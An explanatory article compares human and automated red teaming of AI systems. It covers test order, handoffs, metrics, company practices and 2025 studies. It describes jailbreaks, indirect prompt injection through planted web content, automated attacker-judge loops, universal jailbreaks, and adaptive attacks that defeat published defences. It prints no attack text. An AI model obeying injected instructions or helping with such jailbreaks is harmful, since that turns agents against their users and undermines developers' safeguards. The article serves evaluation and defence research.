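# Human and Automated Red Teaming of AI Systems: Which Should Go First, and How Findings Pass Between Them

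## What the order of testing means and how findings are compared

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find flaws before others do. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a red team stood in for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and AI developers now use it for attacks on language models and the products built around them. AI red teams look for things a model writes or does that its developer wanted to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or sending a private file to a stranger.

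A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Feffer and colleagues object that this leaves nearly everything open, including who should do the attacking. The attacker can be a person or a program, including another language model. A developer who uses both has to decide which goes first and what to pass from one to the other.

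### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and automated attackers

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can act, for instance by browsing the web or sending email) reads, hoping to turn the agent against its own user. OpenAI gives the example of a person who asks an AI to research a holiday. The AI opens a listing, where a comment contains instructions meant for the AI. Language models process everything as one run of text and can mistake content for a command, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever eliminate the problem, The Record reported. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any malicious instruction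 that looks like harmless input, and call the kind that sits in a web page or document "indirect".

In automated red teaming, a program or model writes the attacks and usually also judges whether they worked. Purpura and colleagues describe a loop that many such systems share. An attacker model writes an attack and submits it to the target, a judge model scores the target's reply, and the attacker model uses that score to revise the attack and try again. The loop often begins with an example, called a seed, and produces variations of it.

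In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and a classifier pick out the offensive replies, so nobody had to write attacks by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models in conversation and published 38,961 of the attempts.

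### Three orders

In human-first testing, people explore, and automation then repeats, varies or scales what they found. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) did this with image generators in *From Seed to Harvest*. They took 1,000 seeds from an international contest in which people had written innocent-looking prompts that produced unsafe pictures. They sorted the contestants' notes into seven attack strategies and had four language models write variants of every seed under every strategy, which produced 27,650 new prompts.

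In automation-first testing, people review, deepen or extend the results after automated attacks have run. The simplest method that Perez and colleagues tried produced half a million questions, 18,444 of which drew offensive replies. The researchers then clustered failing questions to work out why the chatbot had failed. They also recommend that where a classifier raises many false alarms, testers treat its output only as a list of candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

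The remaining option is alternating rounds, in which people and automation take turns and each round starts from what the previous one found. Several developers test in rounds, using early results to choose which risks to investigate next, but they don't necessarily switch between people and automation from one round to the next.

All three orders involve a handoff, in which a finding passes from people to automation or back, along with any record of it. Most also need triage, which means sorting reported findings as real, duplicate, minor or urgent.

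The order of testing is less clear-cut in real projects. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and point out that people still write the instructions on which the automated attacks depend. So "automation-first" can only mean that nobody explored the target by hand beforehand, because human judgment has already gone into the instructions. Work can also be divided by task instead of by time. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes that, throughout the audit, some activities be automated, some be done by people with automated assistance, and the rest be reserved for people.

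### Why the order could matter

Early findings steer later testing. According to *STAR* (2024), testers with an open brief tend to drift towards flaws that are familiar or easy to exploit, which leaves clusters of near-identical attacks in some areas and blind spots in others. If the first week of testing turns up forty insults and one privacy leak, whoever plans the second week will probably ask for more of one or the other, and either choice will depend on what testers happened to find first.

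Automated attacks also become less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model purely on success and retrained the defending model after every round, in three runs of twelve rounds. By the end, the attackers' success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The spread of their attacks, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of attacks with the same goal, had fallen to about 62% of its starting level, although in two runs it first rose well above that level. A person who took over at the end would have inherited stronger but less varied attacks than one who took over early, when most attacks were weak. The timing of the handoff may therefore matter as much as whether people or automated attackers go first.

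Automated methods that rewrite seed prompts still depend on them, and *AutoRed* (2025) argues that this limits how much of the space of possible attacks they cover. Quaye and colleagues warn that their own method's expansions may repeat existing biases and miss new flaws if the human prompts lack variety. Their expanded set named 535 different places, compared with 58 in the original, but it was also about 28 times larger, which explains part of the gain. The expanded prompts were not consistently stronger, either. Two of the three image classifiers flagged a smaller share of pictures than before (31%, down from 41%, for the nudity detector), while the third flagged more than twice as large a share.

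Instructions also affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks with one attacker model and one method, changing only the instructions and the target. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 from switching target models. A human-first phase produces worked examples, and attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included such examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. The examples were part of five whole templates, so other features of the templates may explain part of that gap.

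Repairs made between rounds of testing also affect the comparison. If a developer fixes what people found before automated testing starts, the automated attacks face a harder target and will look less effective than they are. Ganguli and colleagues count updating the model as part of red teaming, and two of their four model types relied on data from attacks on an earlier model. One of those two was the hardest to attack at every size. Tava's experiment suggests how large this effect can be. Late in training, the attackers' median success rate against the current, retrained defender was about 40%, well below their rate against the frozen original, though the test goals were different. A developer can avoid this problem by testing both methods on a frozen copy of the target.

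The first phase also uses money and time that the next one lacks. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Human hours are usually the scarce part. Collecting the seeds for *From Seed to Harvest* took months, while expanding them took about twelve hours of computing. Somebody has to read the output of automated testing, even though it uses little of the budget to run and so seems to favour going first. Reading the 18,444 offensive replies from Perez and colleagues' simplest method, at one minute each, would take a reviewer nearly eight 40-hour weeks.

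### Four yardsticks

To say that one order "found more", a study has to count something, and there are at least four things it could count.

Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it means little unless the study defines an attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older method got one response for each harmful request, while the newer one got 392 and needed only one of them to succeed. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

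Measured success rates also depend on the judge. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and a judge correctly rates 80% of each system's replies. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, the measured rates average 60% and 46%. Human judges can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the crowdworkers' attacks for Ganguli and colleagues, agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

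Scenario coverage is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. An attacker with a lower success rate per attempt can have higher coverage if it makes more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. For example, an automated attacker that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts and makes 200 per scenario would have an expected coverage of about 63%, while a person who succeeds in 5% of attempts and has time for 10 per scenario would have about 40%.

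| Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in every scenario | 200 | 63% |
| 5% in every scenario | 10 | 40% |
| 5% in every scenario | 20 | 64% |
| 1% in half the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 200 | 43% |

With ten attempts, the person breaks fewer scenarios than the automated attacker, despite being ten times better per attempt. With twenty, the person breaks as many, so which side breaks more depends on how many attempts each makes.

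These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Attempts are rarely independent, since a second try is often a variation on the first, and scenarios are rarely equally hard. The last row keeps the automated attacker's average at 0.5% but concentrates its successes in half of the scenarios, and coverage drops by twenty points. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Across most settings of a model, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20%, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied with how evenly the successes were spread.

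An attacker can succeed often while using few distinct techniques, meaning the ideas behind attacks rather than their wording. The most successful attacker that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it had found only one good trick, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. A large number of human attempts doesn't guarantee variety either. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a class of role-play attacks that appeared in none of the crowd's 38,961 attempts. *AutoPI* (2026) reports technique diversity as a separate result, whereas most earlier automated injection attackers aimed for a high success rate and didn't address variety explicitly. Earlier work cited in *AutoPI* found that attackers rewarded directly for variety tend to game the measure.

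Severity is how much harm a flaw could do if someone exploited it, not how easily an attacker can trigger it. It is probably the most important measure for a developer deciding what to fix first, and it is the hardest to apply. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to rate how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal and left the ratings out. They also doubted whether the crowdworkers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons or drugs. Success rates don't measure severity. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from one published test set and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was plainly fine in two. A success rate would count an answer to any of the ten as a full success.

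### Comparing attackers and comparing orders

Researchers sometimes test people and automation against the same targets to see which breaks more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) made this comparison, using a competition with $20,000 in prizes for the human side. The side that wins such a comparison isn't necessarily the one that should go first.

Suppose people break 60 of 100 scenarios, automation breaks 50, and 40 are common to both. Together they break 70. They would break the same 70 if automation went first, because neither side sees the other's results, nobody repairs anything in between, and each has its own budget. A fair contest between the two requires these conditions, so its results don't depend on which goes first.

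If each side can use the other's findings, the same contest score could support starting with either one. Automation, which lost the contest, should start if it can break its 50 scenarios overnight and leave people free to spend all their hours on the other 50. People should start if they find a technique that automation can then use to break twenty scenarios neither side had broken alone. The best order depends on how much each side adds once it has the other's findings, which a contest doesn't measure.

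An experiment comparing the two orders would need two identical copies of a target. One team would test the first copy with people going first, and a comparable team would test the second with automation going first. Both teams would have the same total hours and queries and follow the same rule about repairs. Graders would then score the severity of each finding without knowing which order produced it. *From Seed to Harvest* made a related comparison between automation given human seeds, human strategies, or both. But people always went first, so it tested what to hand over, not when to do it.

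Such an experiment would also have to settle how to divide credit between people and automation. If automation turns one person's seed into five hundred working variants, automation gets most of the credit when successful attacks are counted, but the person gets it when techniques are counted. *CART* (2026) describes labeling every automated test as a replay of a stored seed, an adaptation of one, an expansion of one, or a test generated without any seed. These labels help assign credit by letting readers separate coverage of known cases from new exploration.

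## Expert findings turned into automated tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each described a human-first process led by experts. OpenAI's description is detailed enough to trace a single finding through the process. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company works with outside experts, as it has since launching its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying, although nobody intended it to.

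### One finding at OpenAI, step by step

The process starts with threat modelling, which means working out who could be harmed, how, and by whom or what, before anyone attacks the system. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they see the model first. They draw on early test results, the abilities they expect the model to have, past policy problems and likely uses. Outside testers then refine or add to these priorities. For a model that speaks, deliberate voice fraud would be an obvious risk to include, but it is harder to predict that the model might copy its user's voice by accident. Ahmad and colleagues give this as an example of a novel risk that red teaming uncovered.

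OpenAI picks testers to suit the system. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, while misinformation and biased images mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI may also consider testers' age, country and languages, as well as their profession. With GPT-4o, it also used the testers' mix of voices and accents to test the model's abilities and refusals across a range of speakers.

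Different versions of a model suit different kinds of testing. An early version without safeguards lets testers see the underlying risks, but the results may be out of date by release. A later version lets them attack the safeguards. Only the released product fully matches what users get, but testing it means waiting until users already have access.

OpenAI asks testers to write up what they find, usually in a set format. These reports commonly include the prompt and reply (or the whole conversation), the type of problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

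OpenAI's staff next ask whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, they have to consider writing one or changing their account of how the model should behave. The voice imitation was related to known risks of fraud and impersonation, but it was also a product fault, because the assistant was supposed to use only its preset voices. An automated test could check that rule, since a program can detect that a voice has drifted from the preset one more easily than it can judge whether a reply would help a fraudster.

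The last step is to turn the findings into automated tests. For GPT-4o, OpenAI drew on the testers' data for both a safeguard and evaluations that detect such drift. Ahmad and colleagues describe the process in more detail for DALL-E 3, where open-ended testing had exposed gaps around misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more like them. A classifier built on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that writes DALL-E 3's image requests had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it enough.

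A finding can also lead to an entirely new test that doesn't need to copy the testers' prompts. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI built evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message that another could read.

### How Anthropic and Microsoft pass findings on

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) sets out a process in which experts first describe a threat and probe the model for it ad hoc. As they come to understand the problem, they standardize their methods and rework their inputs to draw out the harmful behaviour more effectively. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations of those inputs. Anthropic had used this process for national-security risks and election integrity, and said it was eager to try it on other threats.

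Anthropic's experts improve the seeds before the handoff, whereas Ahmad and colleagues stress the policy decision. Reworking the seeds should make the test harder, but it may also make it narrower, because unusual attempts that led nowhere are the most likely to be dropped. Quaye and colleagues' warning about seeds that lack variety would then apply. Anthropic also acknowledges that it does most of its red teaming in English and from an American perspective. Thousands of variations on an American expert's idea of election misinformation would still reflect that perspective.

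At Microsoft, people and automation work side by side within an operation, with no single handoff between them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that the company's AI red team, which dates from 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. That volume made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that can write variations of a seed prompt, run published attack methods against a target and score the replies. An operator first chooses which harm to look for, then picks whichever PyRIT components are useful. The paper recommends starting from a real-world consequence and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it.

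In one of its smaller cases, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, then submitted each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss would have meant very little. Repeating the prompts let the team measure how often the generator made the boss a man, though a person still had to suspect the bias and examine the pictures.

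### Severe findings and who made them

The three accounts give only examples of findings, which the companies chose themselves. None breaks down the number of findings by severity or by whether a person or a tool found them. OpenAI's testers assign risk levels, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many findings fell into each.

In Microsoft's most serious example, operators combined several techniques to attack a complete product and steal private user data. They wrote the malicious instructions by hand and had to see how the parts of the product fitted together. In another operation, the team scanned the services behind a video-processing application and found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal resources and gain extra privileges. This was an ordinary security flaw in an AI product, and an automated attacker that only exchanged messages with the model would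 probably have missed it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with helping the team find important vulnerabilities faster and cover more risks. That may well be true, but none of their five case studies mentions PyRIT, so readers can't tell whether it found severe flaws by itself or mainly helped operators confirm and extend their own findings.

Anthropic assigns testers by expected severity. It says that high-risk threats call for sophisticated methods and outside experts, such as the organization Thorn for child safety. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reported that Anthropic sees crowdsourced and public testing as offering more breadth than depth. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it makes it hard to compare them with crowds or automated programs. If only experts look for weapons-related failures, only experts will report them,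 even if a crowd or a program might have found them too.

### The argument for starting with people

Supporters of this order argue that somebody has to decide what counts as harm before a program can look for it. Existing benchmarks measure what Bullwinkel and colleagues call "preexisting notions of harm", so they are little help when a model gains an ability that nobody has tested before. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers are especially useful when a system is so new that no one can be confident what an ideal benchmark would measure. The voice imitation is a good example, because the words themselves were harmless and an automated attacker whose judge read only transcripts would have found nothing wrong.

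A related argument is that automated attacks need to be guided by human findings. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), people help find a variety of issues, while automation helps produce examples and attacks on a larger scale. Automated attackers had typically either repeated known strategies or come up with new ones that didn't work.

These arguments support having people define harm, but not necessarily having them attack first. A team could write a careful policy without touching the model, then let automation search for violations. The voice case is a good counterexample, since probably nobody had written a rule against accidental imitation before hearing it happen. But for a familiar risk, such as instructions for a known weapon, the definition already exists and the argument is much weaker. Ahmad and colleagues partly accept this, since they write that OpenAI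 decides whether to test an area by hand or with existing evaluations based on how mature those evaluations are.

Models can also decide some of what to test. On the same day that OpenAI published its account of human testing, it described research in which a model proposed specific goals for an automated attacker within a category of forbidden advice that people had chosen. If models become good at choosing categories too, the reason to start with human testers will be that they can notice harms that no existing category covers.

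The resources that expert testing requires can also be a reason to run automation first, at least in familiar areas. Ahmad and colleagues call expert testing resource-intensive and warn that, as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. They suggest that better automated methods could direct people to the most valuable areas and reduce how much undesirable content they read.

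### What a fixed test leaves out

A chemist might record that one reply is alarming and another merely unwise, with notes on why. If both prompts go into an automated test scored as pass or fail, a model that fails only the prompt that drew the alarming reply gets the same mark as a model that fails only the other. The chemist's judgement of severity is lost unless the scoring includes it.

Tests also tend to check whatever is easy to check. The DALL-E 3 evaluation checked how a language model handled the request, not the finished image. That is a reasonable way to catch bad prompts, but it might miss an image that a person would find objectionable if the request seemed harmless. Testers had found a class of wording that got sexual images past the defences of an earlier DALL-E system, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

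The automated judge is probably the weakest point. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models work well as judges for simple tasks, such as deciding whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where the team has had to call in subject experts. Expert judgement is therefore hardest to automate in some of the fields where a flaw could do great damage.

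Some harms depend on how a conversation develops. Microsoft's operators played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm, and the team has been working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. A stored list of prompts can't react to what the model says. OpenAI now partly addresses this with simulated users that hold long conversations about mental health and respond to each reply, though someone still has to decide what counts as a bad reply.

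In return, the developer gets a test that it can easily repeat on every new version. It can also measure how often a problem occurs, which one expert can't establish in an afternoon of probing. The trade is more worthwhile if the developer keeps the original record with the test, so that someone can check it when a score looks odd.

### Where organizations lose findings

A company can have a well-designed process and still fail to act on what its testers find. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. The interviews give an unusually frank view of how testers and developers get along, but they can't show how common a problem is or how OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft operate.

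Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage may mean redesigning the product. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another described getting into the back end of a weather-prediction system and interrupting its sensors. The defenders had no way to fix this severe flaw, and the organization's leaders, who were furious, ordered the attacks to stop.

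Power was also uneven in one government project, where six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. One participant said that testers who worked closely with developers became less creative, because they knew how the developers had trained the model and tended to look for bugs along the same lines.

Some organizations had reduced testing to checking lists of words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a keyword list and discussed only what was on it. This is an extreme version of the fixed test, in which regulators' and managers' past worries determine what testers look for. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained the incentive by saying that the company aimed to be the second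 least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

Expertise can fail to transfer to a new setting even when everyone cooperates. One team building a therapy chatbot had psychologists advise on its training and let it use their standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI gave them, and some grew impatient with their length.

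Eleven of the fifteen testers interviewed about their work had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester who did use a model had been collecting false stories from the web to test a system and couldn't find enough convincing ones. He had ChatGPT rewrite each good example into several, his colleagues adopted the method, and the red team began to lead exercises that the defenders had previously led. This very small human-first handoff worked because the tester already knew which examples were worth multiplying. Another participant wanted experts from many fields to write the first seed examples for automated tools, for much the same reason.

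### How quickly the tests go out of date

OpenAI warned in 2024 that red teaming captures risks at one moment and that models keep changing. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a workshop held that December and similarly concluded that evaluation methods hadn't kept pace with AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that the company replaced older safety tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. OpenAI also retired two of its prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

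The newer jailbreak tests may not stay useful for long either. OpenAI collected a fixed set of attacks that automated systems had generated to jailbreak its GPT models, and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
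| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older model's low scores partly reflect how the attacks were selected, since the attackers had targeted earlier models. Astra's high scores appear to reflect real improvement, because half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. Still, one model almost always failed the biology tests and its successor almost always passed them, and a test on which a model already scores 97% leaves little room to measure further improvement.

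Old tests can also make a model look more secure than outside tests do. On OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks of a similar kind, with up to 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated that at least one would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen independent attempts at OpenAI's internal failure rate would succeed in only about 3% of scenarios, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. Gray Swan's attacks were presumably harder, or less like the ones OpenAI had prepared for.

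Astra's cybersecurity testing offers the most direct evidence of how useful old findings remain. Reusing them confirmed that earlier fixes still worked, but OpenAI had to search again to find new problems. Previously known jailbreaks revealed no material loss of protection, and systematic variations on established attacks produced no successful exploits on the benchmark. Automated searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added safeguards against them.

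### OpenAI's order in 2026

In 2024, under the process that Ahmad and colleagues described, automated evaluations started from human testers' prompts. By 2026, attacker models such as GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, were writing the fixed jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* recounts that intensive automated red teaming also found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, and that the company then improved GPT-5.6's safeguards against them. For Astra, one measured part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or nearly 23 years on a single chip, not counting the attackers' own computing.

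Experts still shape the process at the beginning, when OpenAI works out which threats matter. For example, it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to prepare for models that could help an expert create a novel pathogen. Some tests still use human attacks as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions difficult requests drawn from both real use and human red teaming. In the newer practice, people define the threats and automation does much more of the exploring than before.

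Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, combining human expertise with automated methods. OpenAI graded the severity of any jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and then by how much of the model's ability survived, since a jailbreak that leaves the model incompetent is less dangerous. The firms found no jailbreaks that met the criteria. This doesn't show that automation outperformed people, because the firms used automation too, and OpenAI's internal searches had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. OpenAI also doesn't say in what order the jailbreak testing took place. If the firms started after engineers had fixed what the automated searches found, they faced a harder target.

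Outside experts can still catch a fault late in the process, sometimes with a fixed test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organization received access to the model on October 26. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models had shown some refusals when tested the same way. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, including one that refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the early variant's lack of refusals would have mattered only if the filters failed.

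## Two 2025 comparisons with opposite results

In 2025, two groups of researchers each compared human and automated attackers on the same targets, and they got opposite results. In April, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed attacks on a puzzle site run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated their attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who typed everything by hand. In October, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that people, as a group, broke all 29 scenarios that both they and a search algorithm had attacked, while the algorithm broke 69%.

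Both results can be true. The studies used different targets, meant different things by "automated" and, above all, counted success differently.

### A crowd against one search algorithm

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, was mainly intended to test defences. It adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *AutoPI* cites similar work in which adaptive attacks with access to the models' internals succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences tested.

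People and the search algorithm were compared only on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks in a simulated office, such as reading a calendar or answering Slack messages. Each scenario pairs a task the user wants done with one the attacker wants done.

The algorithm ran the usual loop of attacking, scoring and revising, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker model. It based new attacks on a varied set of its best earlier attacks and could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

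The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online prize competition. They typed an attack into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and tried again. They saw the target models only under pseudonyms and didn't know that some challenges had a defence. By contrast, when the defence was a filter, the search algorithm received the filter's confidence score after each attempt.

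The algorithm broke 20 of the 29 shared scenarios (69%), and somebody in the competition broke each of the other nine. But only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the algorithm, and the other two broke fewer than it did. So one run of the algorithm was roughly as good as one determined person, and the perfect human score came from combining many people's results.

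Adding more people raises coverage for the same reason that adding more attempts does, even if most of the people are weak attackers. The algorithm ran only once per scenario, although its results varied widely between runs. If every run had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three runs per scenario would break 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but the researchers also expect repeated runs to help significantly.

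They report that people also needed fewer queries. In that comparison, each participant seems to have had the full query budget, so a crowd with 50 queries each could have made thousands of attempts in total.

The human attackers had a harder task than the algorithm in one respect. In the competition, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the algorithm needed only the attacker's. The researchers dropped this requirement when they counted human successes in the main text, but the entrants had still competed under it.

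The human competitors would have looked much worse if success had been measured per submission. The paper's appendix lists 30 combinations of a model and a defence, and in 18 of them fewer than 5% of human submissions succeeded. Three combinations show a rate of 0.0%, which seems to conflict with the statement that competitors beat every challenge. The stricter success test could explain this, and so could rounding, since one success in 3,000 attempts would appear as 0.0%.

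The algorithm's success rate depended heavily on the target model. On a wider set of AgentDojo scenarios, it succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% against GPT-5 Mini, with both models using a defence called Spotlighting. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting it would probably have helped more than running it longer. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. They didn't catalogue the techniques that people used, so the study doesn't show whether people or the algorithm used more varied attacks.

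### Typed and scripted attacks at Dreadnode

Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days on 30 puzzles from Crucible, Dreadnode's site of free AI security puzzles. In most of the 30, the user has to get a language model to reveal a hidden string called a flag. Users can type into a chat window or send attempts from a program, for which the site supplies example code.

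Their headline rates count pairs of a user and a puzzle, so someone who tried four puzzles is counted four times. A pair is a success if the user eventually solved the puzzle, however many attempts it took. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

Users automated at least some of their attack in 347 pairs, about 5% of the total. In 160 of these they used only automation and solved 76.9%. In the other 187 they mixed automated and manual sessions and solved 63.1%. Manual users had a lower success rate but produced more than 90% of all the solutions because there were so many of them.

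Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, but that rate was often based on very few users. The approximate numbers in the last column below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Puzzle | Solved by hand | Solved with automation | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a model write a set phrase (puppeteer3) | 52% | 72% | 32 |
| Extract a hidden string (whatistheflag3) | 51% | 50% | 14 |
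| Reach protected data through a chatbot (librarian) | 41% | 25% | 4 |
| Reach protected data through a chatbot (popcorn) | 0% | 50% | 22 |
| Make an agent run unauthorized commands (turtle) | 8% | 75% | 4 |
| Make an agent run unauthorized commands (brig1) | 4% | 6% | 16 |

The two database puzzles gave opposite results, although their tasks are much the same. On popcorn, only about four users relied on manual attacks alone, so their 0% success rate is weak evidence. One automated session on that puzzle found the flag only on its 614th attempt, and few people would type that many variations by hand.

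Automated users didn't get their higher score by choosing easier puzzles. If they had solved each puzzle at the manual users' rate, their overall score would have been about 48%, almost the same as the manual users' score. Their higher score is more likely due to who automated their attacks and how long they kept going.

Crucible didn't record which users automated their attacks, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They grouped attempts into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated. Sessions with ten or fewer counted as manual. For less obvious cases, they used a classifier based on features such as the number of requests and the regularity of their timing, then gave the suspicious sessions to two language models. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions as automated and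 GPT-4o flagged 881. The researchers accept that their method probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

These rules partly measure persistence rather than automation. A user who tried three prompts and left would count as a manual failure, while anyone who sent a thousand requests in one session would count as automated. Many users were casual, since half made 18 attempts or fewer and 41% never solved anything. People who write a program to attack a puzzle are also likely to be more skilled and committed than the average user, so some of automation's advantage probably comes from their skill and persistence.

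When manual users succeeded, their median time was 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. The paper reports that manual users were 5.2 times faster, though these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. The two medians also cover different mixes of puzzles. Someone who solves a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it, so automated attacks were more common on puzzles that users had already failed to solve manually.

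Speed also varied by type of puzzle. On one hidden-string puzzle, successful manual attacks took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8. On the popcorn puzzle, manual attacks took 167 minutes and automated ones took 82. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation works best on puzzles that reward systematic variation, which fits the success rates. But manual solvers were about 13 minutes faster on that type of puzzle, so the work doesn't divide neatly into systematic search for programs and invention for people.

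Dreadnode later tested AI agents on the same site without a person directing each attack. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on a larger set of 70 puzzles, normally giving each model ten runs at each puzzle. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 at least once. Four of 69 people solved the puzzle turtle, and three of the models solved it in one run out of ten. No model solved brig1, which five people had solved, or its sequel brig2, which two people had solved. No model solved popcorn or librarian either.

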